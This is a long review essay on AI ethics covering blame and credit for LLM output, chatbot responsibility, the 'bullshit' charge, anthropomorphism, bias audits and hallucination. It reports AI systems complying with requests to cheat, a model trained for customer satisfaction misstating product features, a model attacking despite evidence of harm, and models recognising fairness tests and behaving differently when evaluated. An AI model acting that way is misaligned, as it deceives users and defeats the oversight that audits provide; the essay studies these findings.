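LLMs also raise the question of who deserves praise. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), start from two ordinary principles. Carelessness is enough to make someone blameworthy for a bad result, but credit for a good one takes effort, talent or sacrifice. Suppose a doctor has an LLM write a leaflet for patients and hands it out unread. The doctor is fully to blame if the leaflet gives the wrong dose, but earns very little praise if it is clear and accurate.

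The principles apply well beyond LLMs. A host who serves a shop-bought cake gets no credit for the taste, but would be to blame for ignoring the allergy label. LLMs change how much work the principles cover. Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect "achievement gaps", where skilled people supervise systems that produce what they used to produce themselves, so fewer people can be proud of the work.

One reply is that checking takes skill too. A doctor who spots a wrong dose in a fluent paragraph has used years of training and deserves credit for it. This reply becomes weaker as models improve, because a checker who rarely finds errors has few chances to show that skill. Credit may also depend on earlier effort, such as training a model on one's own writing.

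Brian Earp and colleagues tested that last possibility in *Credit and blame for AI-generated content* (2024), an experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants judged someone who had produced helpful or harmful text alone, with a standard LLM, or with an LLM personalised on that person's earlier work. They generally gave users of the personalised model more credit for helpful text than users of the standard one. The type of model made no significant difference to blame for harmful text, with a partial exception in China. Judgements of credit seem more sensitive to past effort than judgements of blame, roughly as the argument implies.

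### Whether anyone stands behind a chatbot's word

Philosophers call statements, promises and orders "speech acts", because they do things as well as convey information. Someone who tells a friend that the bank is open on Sunday becomes answerable to that friend for the truth of that statement. If the bank is shut, the friend can complain, but a passer-by normally can't. Löhr argues that chatbots create a special kind of responsibility gap. When a chatbot writes "Ibuprofen is safe for you" to a customer, this looks like a statement made to her, but it is unclear who is answerable to her for its truth.

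Several philosophers treat the chatbot as a proxy. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, for example, attribute its speech acts ultimately to the people and companies behind it. Löhr agrees about purchases. If someone orders chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology. But he also imagines a future Alexa that is still learning its owner's habits, agrees to turn on the oven at six, and fails to do it. Amazon sold a working product and warned that it would make mistakes while it learned, so Löhr thinks a complaint to Amazon would be misplaced. The assistant seems to have made a promise, but no person or company is bound by it.

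Löhr thinks we could either widen the concept of responsibility to cover chatbots or accept that chatbots never really state or promise anything, which would leave us without words for what they do. He prefers to widen the concept.

He is too quick to infer a lack of commitment from a lack of control. Companies are often bound by words that no manager foresaw, for instance when a shop assistant quotes a price. The company is committed because it put the assistant at the counter to answer customers. The pharmacy gave its chatbot the same job, so it plausibly owes the customer a true answer even if nobody there was careless. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view of an airline's chatbot in 2024.

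Löhr's argument is stronger for a general-purpose chatbot whose developer has told users not to rely on it for medical advice. Perhaps nobody has vouched for its answers, but the idea that no one has made a statement is less mysterious than Löhr suggests. People learn the temperature from a thermometer without supposing that anyone has given their word, and they trust it to the extent that it has proved reliable. The moral objection is then to the chatbot's design, because it writes "I promise" and "I apologise", which invites a kind of trust that makes sense only if someone is bound by those words.

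### Whether a model can be responsible

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, a paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that no LLM built on the transformer, today's usual design, can bear responsibility. In Keshet's view, a responsible agent must be able to commit itself to what it does, which requires having thoughts that mean something to it and being able to regard its actions as its own. Keshet identifies these abilities with the free will that responsibility requires, and holds that LLMs lack them. If Keshet is right, such a model cannot fill the gap left when no person is responsible for what it writes.

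Keshet compares an LLM to a thermometer. A reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if it is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake. A model's choice of tokens is partly random, and Keshet argues that this makes its output unpredictable without making anyone the author. On this view, a model that answers the same question about ibuprofen with "yes" on one run and "no" on the next, as it might, has not changed its mind. Nor does a model become an author by writing out several lines of reasoning and selecting one, because it selects by likelihood, consistency or an external score.

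A defender of machine responsibility could argue that describing a system's mechanism does not settle whether the system has reasons for what it does. A neurologist could describe a surgeon's decision entirely in terms of cells firing, and the surgeon would still have had reasons for it. Keshet answers that having the right organisation does not show that a system's states mean anything to the system. That may be so, but Keshet offers no test for whether they do.

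The defender could also challenge Keshet's account of training. Keshet writes that models learn to predict human text and that sampling happens only after training. This describes the first stage, but in post-training, developers often have a model generate its own answers and reward the better ones. They can also train agents on the results of the agents' own actions. This weakens the claim that a model learns only from patterns in other people's words, though it doesn't prove that a model commits itself to anything.

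The defender's most promising argument comes from compatibilism, the view that people can act freely even if their actions have causes. Many compatibilists ask whether an agent would act differently if given a good reason to. Keshet says that LLMs fail this test because statistical correlations govern their behaviour. But researchers can check whether a model's behaviour changes with the reasons it receives. Mythos 5 did poorly by this standard, because an order not to attack usually stopped it but evidence that it would harm a real person did not. Other models attacked far less often in simulations. This doesn't show that they recognise reasons as reasons, but it does mean that not every transformer shares Mythos 5's failure.

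Even if the defender is right, blaming a model seems unlikely to accomplish anything. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, whom Löhr quotes, point out that a loss of credibility is not bad for a system that has no interests. The chatbot could apologise to the hospitalised customer in seconds and would lose nothing by it. Blaming the model might also let the pharmacy escape blame.

Keshet concludes that responsibility remains with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use these systems, but the argument shows at most that the model cannot bear responsibility. Matthias could accept this and still deny that any person can bear it.

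### Experiments on delegation and blame

The debate about gaps also involves testable claims, such as that people behave worse when they act through a machine. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people instruct machines in tasks where cheating paid. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the work, describes 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants in an account with the same title. In the main task, participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number.

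| How the participant reported the roll | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported it in person | 95% |
| Gave the machine exact rules | About 75% |
| Chose the data to train the machine on | About half |
| Set a goal between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

Honesty fell most when people could set a goal for the machine without explicitly telling it to lie. The researchers attribute this to moral distance between people and their actions. Some participants may also have thought that a profit setting was a legitimate part of the game. Either way, these cases are not responsibility gaps in Matthias's sense, because anyone who asks a machine to maximise profit from reported die rolls can work out how it will do so.

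In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, and either people or LLMs carried them out. When the instructions called for outright cheating, human agents complied 42% of the time in the die task and 26% in a tax game, while GPT-4 complied 93% and 61% of the time. Most human agents refused even though they could earn a bonus for doing what the instructions intended. Delegating to a person therefore adds someone else who may refuse to cheat, a check these models mostly failed to provide. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on cheating in the user's own instructions, but a user who wants to cheat will leave it out. GPT-4 and the other models tested (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are old by now, so current models may comply at different rates.

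Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, asked 34 people whom they blamed for manipulative chatbot replies. Each participant read 11 scenarios, each with a manipulative and a neutral reply. When a chatbot claimed professional authority and gave a licence number, 22 blamed the company, eight the model and two the user. When a chatbot gave academic references that looked invented, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Six people blamed the user for being taken in by flattery. In the scenario closest to the ibuprofen case, a chatbot praised someone for stopping their medication, and one participant at first found the reply "heart-warming". Some participants felt that a disclaimer put the company in a "grey area".

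The sample was small and young, and the cases were hypothetical, but even a larger survey could not show who ought to be blamed. A company that built a deceptive chatbot is no less guilty because its users blame the model. Participants' answers also varied between scenarios, although there is a company behind both the chatbot that invents references and the one that claims a licence. Surveys can, however, show whether people share the intuition that someone must be held responsible, which is part of Da Silva's definition of a gap. Not all of Shi and colleagues' participants shared it, since two held nobody responsible for the chatbot with the licence number.

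Experiments can also affect who is to blame by changing what people can foresee. In 2020, a company that gave an agent only a profit target might have been surprised when the agent cheated. Surprise is a much weaker excuse since Köbis and colleagues published their findings.

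## Philosophical argument: objections that do not depend on measured harm

Some critics object to chatbots even when the answers are right. They hold that a chatbot produces text without regard for truth, that its human manner deceives people, or that students owe it to themselves to write without one. A trial that found no harm to users would not refute these objections.

### The charge of bullshit

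In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lying. A liar keeps track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. The University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* gives the example of politicians who may not know the facts and just want to sound competent. Some of what they say may be correct, but only by luck.

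In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT produces bullshit. Their weaker claim is that it produces "soft bullshit", text made without concern for truth, whether or not anyone means to mislead. They argue that if ChatGPT has no intentions, it does not intend to tell the truth, and that any intentions it does have come from its developers, who designed it to produce text that looks as if a person wrote it. ChatGPT will often be right, because true sentences are often likely ones, but text made without concern for truth can still be true.

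Hicks and his co-authors make the stronger claim that ChatGPT produces "hard bullshit", which also misleads people about the speaker's aims. Training shaped the program to come across as an ordinary conversational partner with beliefs and purposes, and they think this function may amount to an intention to deceive. They concede that this depends on disputed views about minds, but add that even if the program intends nothing, people often use it to deceive, as when a student hands in its essay.

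The first half of the weaker argument is too broad, since a pocket calculator has no intentions either and nobody calls its sums bullshit. Hicks and his co-authors could answer that engineers design calculators to be right and chatbots to be convincing. But the argument would then depend on what developers train a model to do, which varies. Training a model to predict text rewards likely words, while later training can reward correct sums, working code or an admission of ignorance. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, argues more cautiously that LLMs can bullshit, in the sense of answering factual questions without first assessing whether the answer is true, but need not if they have suitable guardrails. Routledge, in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, wants concepts that identify particular faults instead of a blanket moral judgement.

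The charge also needs a moral premise. Frankfurt thought indifference to truth was dangerous because civilised life depends on respect for the difference between true and false, but that is partly a prediction of harm. The charge could instead rest on the premise that anyone who offers people answers owes them a reasonable effort to get those answers right, whether or not harm follows. On this view, a pharmacy would wrong a customer by letting its chatbot guess the answer to a question about ibuprofen, even if the guess was correct.

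### Measuring indifference to truth

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to turn the charge into a number. They compare what a model claims with what it "believes", meaning the probability it gives to a statement being true. To find this probability, they put a multiple-choice question to the model and look at how likely each answer is as its first token. The index is:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q))

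Here μ₁ is the average probability for statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of all the probabilities, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. The quantity r is a correlation between belief and claim.

Suppose a model assigns four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it claims that the first two are true and the last two false, r is about 0.99 and the index is about 0.01. If it claims that the first and last are true and the middle two false, r is 0 and the index is 1, because its claims are uncorrelated with its beliefs. A model that claimed the opposite of everything it believed would also score about 0.01, since a liar has to keep track of the truth, but its r would be about -0.99, so the sign of r distinguishes it from an honest model.

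In the main experiment, set in a simulated shop, an assistant built on a small Llama model described the cheapest of three products to a customer who wanted a particular feature. The researchers compared the model before and after training that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature was present, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
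| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. More than 80% of the trained model's responses got the top satisfaction rating.

This is the best evidence for the charge, but it also counts against its general form. Hicks and his co-authors held that the way ChatGPT works makes it bullshit even when it is right. In the shop experiment, the same kind of model tracked the facts fairly well until the researchers trained it to please. Indifference to truth therefore seems to come in degrees and to depend on the developer's choices, much as Fisher argued. The models tested were also small and are now old, and few developers train only for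 a shopper's immediate satisfaction.

The index does not measure accuracy, so a model that sincerely reports false beliefs gets a good (low) score. This is deliberate, because rates of false output are a separate matter, but it means a low index is no reason to trust an answer. A model that claimed every statement was true would be a perfect example of indifference to truth, yet the correlation behind the index is undefined when the claims never vary. The "belief" is itself a model output, given in response to a different question, and a philosopher who doubts that LLMs believe anything will not accept it as a belief. The index also cannot show an intention to mislead, which hard bullshit requires.

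It also misses paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, as when a salesperson praises a fund's past returns and omits the risks. Liang and colleagues had another LLM look for this and three other faults: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers and unsupported claims. After the training, all four became more common, and paltering did nearly twice as much damage to customers' choices. However, human raters barely agreed about which replies had these faults, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The LLM judge matched the majority of raters 70–90% of the time.

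### Deception by human-like design

Hard bullshit overlaps with an older complaint, that developers deceive people by making programs seem human. They give a chatbot a name and a warm tone, and have it write "I". Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, separate this kind of design from anthropomorphism, which is the user's tendency to see a mind in the chatbot. A company chooses its design, but it is not solely to blame for the user's tendency, because people also see fear and pursuit in a film of moving triangles.

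One reply is that users know they are talking to a machine, and someone with no false belief has not been deceived. Critics answer that knowing is not enough. Freire and colleagues compare fluent text to a cloud that looks like a face, because the impression of a mind may persist even in someone who knows the text comes from a machine. 4TU.Ethics' November 2026 blog post *I know very well, but all the same…* attributes the problem to desire. If people want something to understand them, teaching them how chatbots work will not remove that wish.

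The post's example is Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary. In the 1960s Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. The story is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. She may have wanted privacy without thinking ELIZA understood her, as people do when they write in a diary.

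Even if critics are right about how people respond to chatbots, "manipulation" may be a more accurate word than "deception". A film does not deceive an audience that weeps for an invented character. Unlike a film, a chatbot gives advice that people act on, and a company can use its show of affection to keep them talking or sell them something. Manipulation can wrong people by bypassing their judgement, even if they end up no worse off.

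Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2023), in *ChatGPT*, challenge the contrast between what a chatbot appears to be and what it really is, on which the complaint of deception rests. They trace this contrast to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who mistake shadows for real things, and find it on every side of the debate. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, said that ChatGPT only looked revolutionary to the public. Critics warn that it only seems to understand. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, thought a chatbot's talk revealed real sentience. All of them assume that we must find out what lies behind the words before we can decide how to respond. The usual remedy for deception, a notice that the chatbot is just a machine, rests on the same assumption.

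Coeckelbergh and Gunkel would drop the contrast and treat a conversation as a performance in which people, technology and language produce meaning together, with none of them fully in control. This works well for some uses, such as a novelist working out a plot with a chatbot, who can judge the plot without deciding whether the chatbot understood it. But someone who has spent months exchanging messages on a dating site wants to know whether the other party is a person, and learning that it isn't would tell them something about what was real. The notice will also do little to weaken the impression of a mind if that impression persists even when people know they are talking to a chatbot. Critics would do better to demand design changes, such as chatbots that never claim to have feelings.

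### Duties to oneself

In *Should I Use ChatGPT to Write My Papers?*, Aylsworth and Castro (2024) defend an objection in which the person wronged is the user. They discuss humanities papers, where a student has to argue for or against a claim, such as that eating meat is wrong. They think students should write these papers themselves but reject the usual explanations of why.

One objection to students writing with chatbots is that it is cheating, but something still seems to be missing when a professor allows it. Another is that students will lose an ability. But people have lost many abilities without much regret, such as changing a typewriter ribbon, and not every impressive ability is worth keeping. London taxi drivers memorise 25,000 streets, while other drivers get by with a phone. The slogan "writing is thinking" comes closer, but it doesn't explain why this thinking is worth the trouble,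 since counting the blades of grass in a garden is also hard work. Getting a job may not remain a good reason either, because employers may stop caring who or what writes the reports.

Aylsworth and Castro look for something that is valuable for its own sake and that writing papers serves unusually well. They find it in what Immanuel Kant called humanity, the capacity to set and pursue one's own ends. They argue that nobody can consistently deny its value, because anyone who gives reasons against it is using it. Kant also held that people must respect this capacity in themselves as well as in others. The argument then runs:

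1. People have a duty to cultivate their own humanity.
2. Someone with such a duty should take a good and unusual opportunity to fulfil it, unless there is a good reason not to.
3. Writing a humanities paper is an opportunity of this kind.
4. So students should write their own humanities papers.

The second step is needed because the duty leaves some freedom about when and how to fulfil it. Aylsworth and Castro borrow an example from David Velleman, in which someone who swims twice a week to keep fit wakes up and doesn't feel like going. Velleman argues that if not feeling like it is reason enough to stay in bed, the swimmer was never committed. The third step relies on the students' age. Many are choosing a career and a way of life for the first time, and writing a paper on the ethics of eating animals, with comments from an expert, gives them practice in deciding what matters.

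Aylsworth and Castro take most seriously the objection that AI makes people more capable. Chess players have improved by studying with programs, so perhaps writers will too. They reply that Magnus Carlsen mastered chess first, and that a beginner who let a program choose the moves would never learn the game. For some assignments, they would ban even light uses, such as rephrasing a sentence, because students can use these to disguise heavier ones and can deceive themselves about the difference. They see nothing wrong with having a chatbot write up a travel expenses claim. They also accept that the duty depends on well-designed assignments and careful feedback, so teachers and those who fund them have obligations too.

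The argument for the first step is doubtful. People can use a thing without having to accept that it is valuable for its own sake. For example, a campaigner can spend money on printing a pamphlet against money. Philosophers have also asked how a duty to oneself could bind anyone, since the person it protects could waive it. Aylsworth and Castro draw on Paul Schofield's answer that a student who neglects the capacity now wrongs a future self, who cannot yet consent.

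The swimming example is too strict. Someone who swims on ninety mornings and stays in bed on ten for no good reason is clearly committed to keeping fit, and a student who writes nine papers and has ChatGPT write the tenth may be just as committed to thinking independently. The argument is stronger against habitual use than against a single use. It also depends partly on evidence. If students who used chatbots learned to examine their values just as well as those who didn't, the third step would fail, so experiments on loss of skill are relevant.

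### Whether using a model could wrong it

Another objection is that if LLMs can suffer, it may be wrong to make them work for us, whatever the benefit to users. Present evidence cannot settle whether they can suffer. A model trained on human writing would produce convincing sentences about pain whether or not it felt any, so the statements that persuaded Lemoine prove little. A model's denials also prove little, because developers can train it to deny having feelings. Freire and colleagues point out that being able to plan and act does not imply being able to feel, so skill is no better guide. Examining a model's internal workings would help only if researchers agreed on which physical processes produce experience, and they do not. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel question whether moral standing should depend on what an entity is, but anyone who rejects that criterion needs some other reason to treat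 a chatbot differently from a calculator.

Proof that an AI system had subjective experience would not end the ethical argument. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers to imagine working at a technology company ten years in the future and coming to believe that its largest model had subjective experience. Of the 178 who were told nothing about safeguards, 54% supported the project and 20% opposed it. A model could have experiences without suffering, so those supporters might have answered differently about a model in pain.

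### People who oppose AI on moral grounds

Verasight's *Most Americans land in the middle on whether AI is moral* reports a survey of 1,000 Americans in February and March 2025, in which 36% thought AI more immoral than moral, 25% thought the reverse and 39% chose neither. Only 8% called it extremely immoral.

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper, found that between 6% and 44% of its American participants opposed AI outright, depending on the use. A majority of opponents said their views would stay the same even if AI proved safe and beneficial, according to a co-author's summary in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026). An earlier version of the paper found this pattern in three of the four uses studied: art, companionship and legal work. The paper also analysed 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found moral language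 about AI at levels comparable to those for vaccines and genetically modified food, with the sharpest rise just after ChatGPT's launch.

Attitudes to art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions were also correlated, and a single underlying factor explained them best. The researchers take this as a sign that people start from a moral intuition and find reasons afterwards. The survey does not establish this, though it may be true of many opponents. An illustrator who objects that companies used artists' work without consent has a reason that holds even if the technology is safe and beneficial. Someone who distrusts AI companies has a reason to oppose all four uses. To distinguish these people from those who are rationalising, researchers would have to ask whether each person would still object if the fact behind their objection were different, for example if every artist had agreed and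 been paid.

*What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), by contrast, describes a German study of 71 AI scenarios in which perceived risks and benefits explained most of the variation in people's judgements, and benefits counted for more than risks. The two findings are compatible, because a minority can object whatever the benefits while most people's views depend on what they expect to gain. The German scenarios also dealt mainly with AI's capabilities and their consequences, which invites people to think about outcomes.

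*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, a registered experiment, sets a more demanding test than a single hypothetical question. It offers participants an alternative system that improves on the existing one by 1%, then 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and continues up to 100% for those who still refuse. It repeats these offers separately for performance, equal treatment and cost, and counts the people who refuse every one. Their refusals would show that no gain on those three measures was enough for them, though some might accept a system that addressed a different concern, for example by making a person answer for its mistakes.

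A refusal to bargain over an objection, however well researchers measure it, does not show that the objection is right. Many opponents of slavery would have kept their view even if economists had shown that slavery made everyone richer. Many opponents of interracial marriage were just as unmoved by evidence that it did no harm. A survey could have found both groups equally firm without showing which was right.

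## Tests of models: biased and false output

Critics of biased and false output rely on claims that researchers can test by questioning the models, unlike people who would oppose AI however well it worked. The critics' moral premises are widely shared: people with the same qualifications or symptoms should get the same treatment whatever their race or sex, people should be honest about how sure they are of what they present as fact, and advisers should take more care when a mistake could do more harm.

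### The matched-pair audit

Researchers usually test whether a model treats groups differently by borrowing a method from labour economists, who send employers pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In the LLM version, a researcher gives a model the same CV twice, once under a name common among white Americans and once under one common among Black Americans, and asks each time whether to interview the candidate. Other audits change a pronoun, a dialect or a stated ethnicity. Everything else is identical, so qualifications can't explain a consistent difference in the model's answers.

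Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 pairs and the model gives both versions the same answer in 960 of them. In 26 pairs it picks only the white name, and in 14 only the Black name. The gap in interview rates is (26 − 14)/1,000, or 1.2 percentage points. If names made no difference, each of the 40 split pairs would be like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

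Here b and c are the two counts, so the statistic is 11²/40, or about 3.0. Chance alone would exceed the usual cutoff of 3.84 about one time in twenty, so this gap could easily be luck. With 10,000 pairs and counts of 260 and 140, the gap would still be 1.2 points, but the statistic would be about 35, far more than chance could plausibly explain.

Researchers who make many comparisons need a stricter cutoff for statistical significance, because 36 tests of a fair model would produce about two "significant" results by chance. They also need to know how often the model changes its answer when they repeat an identical request. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites earlier work in which a clinical agent changed its answer in 8.7% of repeats overall, and in 17.9% of those about caution with controlled drugs. If swapping a patient's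 sex changes 10% of a model's answers, most of that may be noise. But random changes are equally likely to go in either direction, so they can't explain a large and consistent gap between groups.

### Audits of hiring and medicine

Early LLMs often showed the prejudices that critics feared. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models text in African American English or standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked about the writer. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, and in hypothetical trials more often convicted them and sentenced them to death. The same models were much more favourable when asked openly about Black people. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback had hidden the prejudice without removing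 it.

Audits that use names have since produced a different pattern. For *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran 24,024 pairs of applications for real American jobs through each of 14 models. The oldest, GPT-3.5 from 2023, picked only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those results are not significant under a stricter cutoff that accounts for multiple comparisons. Of the 12 newer models tested for sex bias, ten favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points.

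Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in post-training explain the reversal, but they did not test this. They consider a preference in either direction unfair. Making up for discrimination elsewhere might justify an employer in openly adopting a small preference for Black applicants, but it would not justify getting one by accident with its software.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, for bias in handling job applications, loan applications and emergency patients. The models rated each case, made a yes-or-no decision about it and ranked it against others. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. To check that their method could detect bias, the researchers planted artificial gaps in some of the medical rankings. The method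 reliably detected the larger gaps but not the smallest, so the tests may have missed slight biases.

Human prejudice in medicine is well documented. American patients from racial and ethnic minorities receive less pain relief than white patients, and an early audit found unequal treatment by GPT-3 as well. Young and Matthews gave 17 models written cases of patients in pain, changing only race and sex. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their main study showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple testing, and the models' pain estimates for different groups were equivalent to within one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The evidence on opioids is weaker because a smaller study in the same paper could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points between groups.

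Responses varied far more between models than between patients. The white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. A patient could reasonably complain that treatment depended on which software the hospital had bought, even though that isn't racial discrimination.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, did find the traditional bias in favour of men. They had five older models estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions with the same work history. Every model's estimates averaged 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the men, whether it played an ordinary recruiter or a senior one. The versions also carried stereotyped descriptions, such as "technical" for a man and "understanding" for a woman. When the researchers made the descriptions identical, a man's name, title and pronouns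 still raised the estimate in three of four models playing the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing the senior one.

### Why audits disagree

The disagreement is partly explained by the models' age and partly by the choice of question. Vohra and Ravikiran cite a 2024 study in which models favoured some groups when choosing whom to hire and penalised the same groups when setting pay. Keita and colleagues cite another study, in which bias was strongest in advice on salary negotiation and negligible in answers to benchmark questions. An employer that tests only its interview decisions could miss a bias in the salaries it offers.

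Names are also only one sign of identity, and they suggest class and income as well as race. Hofmann and colleagues found prejudice against a dialect in models whose statements about race were polite, so a model that does well on a test using names may still be biased against a dialect. Keita and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompts included realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

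Models' ability to recognise tests affects fairness audits too. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names, the models always ranked the four versions equal. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, compared with 2% for requests that mixed applications of different quality. In the mixed requests, the advantage of being listed first was about as large as any racial difference the researchers measured.

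Matched-pair tests also miss some kinds of unfairness. A model that marked down career breaks would reject many mothers even if it gave identical CVs the same score. That case is closer to the dispute over COMPAS, where the groups' records differed. One audit of emergency triage cited by Young and Matthews found no harmful effect of race, but found that models gave patients the wrong priority because of homelessness or a psychiatric history. Critics who look only for racism and sexism would overlook these patients.

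### Why models hallucinate

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues trace false statements to both stages of training. In the first stage, a model can learn spelling from patterns in the text, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. They prove that, under certain assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model will be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

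Post-training can teach a model to answer "I don't know" instead of making such errors, but developers compete on benchmarks that discourage this. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". If that answer and a wrong one both score zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score.

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects to score:

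p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which does not fit its own formula.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

"I don't know" scores zero under both rules, so a model that is 50% sure should guess under the usual rule and decline under the new one.

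The choice of t is partly moral, because the penalty sets how many right answers make up for one wrong one. A penalty of three might be reasonable for a history quiz. A pharmacy might want at least 99% confidence before its chatbot tells a customer that two drugs are safe together, which corresponds to a penalty of 99. Kalai and colleagues accept that an ideal penalty might reflect the likely harm, but think this is impractical because the harm varies with the use and the user.

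Their argument shows that developers have an incentive to train models to guess, but not how much hallucination this causes. One experiment gives the argument some support. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had models state their confidence and rewarded them for realistic confidence as well as correct answers. This improved the models' accuracy and made their stated confidence match their results more closely.

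### How often models state falsehoods

No single hallucination rate describes a model. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' test of difficult factual questions, deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one and does not penalise refusals, so t is 0.5 in Kalai's terms. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored barely above zero on the original version in November 2025, so they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67 out of 100 on a version from which the testers have removed questions that had become too easy.

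Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, which together with its score implies that it answers about 12% incorrectly. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Fable 5.2's rate is roughly 57%, while two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest, at 4%. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, comes next with 8%. A model can get a low rate by refusing most questions, so a low rate is little evidence that a model is useful.

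Reducing one kind of failure can also increase another. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 scored seven points higher on this test than its predecessor, but also answered more often when unsure, and that its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

How often a model produces false output depends as much on the task as on the model. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models invented the names of software packages, the ready-made code that programmers install. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, a rate no better than that of the best model of 2024. Such errors are dangerous because a criminal can publish malicious code under a name that models tend to invent. In *HalluWorld* (2026), which tests models on simulated worlds with fully known facts, GPT-5.5's rate of false output ranged from 0% to 37.5% across the 12 hardest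 settings.

Companies' own figures also need careful reading. OpenAI advertises a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra on an "internal hallucination benchmark", down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Based on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, this benchmark appears to measure false claims about what the model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of ordinary facts, built from conversations in which users had reported errors. Astra made substantially fewer mistakes than its predecessor, but OpenAI warns that error rates on such difficult cases are much higher than in normal use.

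Web search reduces hallucination because a model can look up facts it never learned, such as a person's birthday. Kalai and colleagues point out that search does not eliminate hallucination, because the usual scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. Search also exposes models to bad sources, which they may then cite, as Euronews reported in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026).

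### Answers about the news

News is a hard test for search because the facts change daily. The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, produced *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) with the BBC and other members in 18 countries. Journalists assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages and found a significant problem in 45% of them. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31% of answers, and 20% had major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing, according to Library Learning Space. The BBC's results were somewhat better than in its own first study in February 2025.

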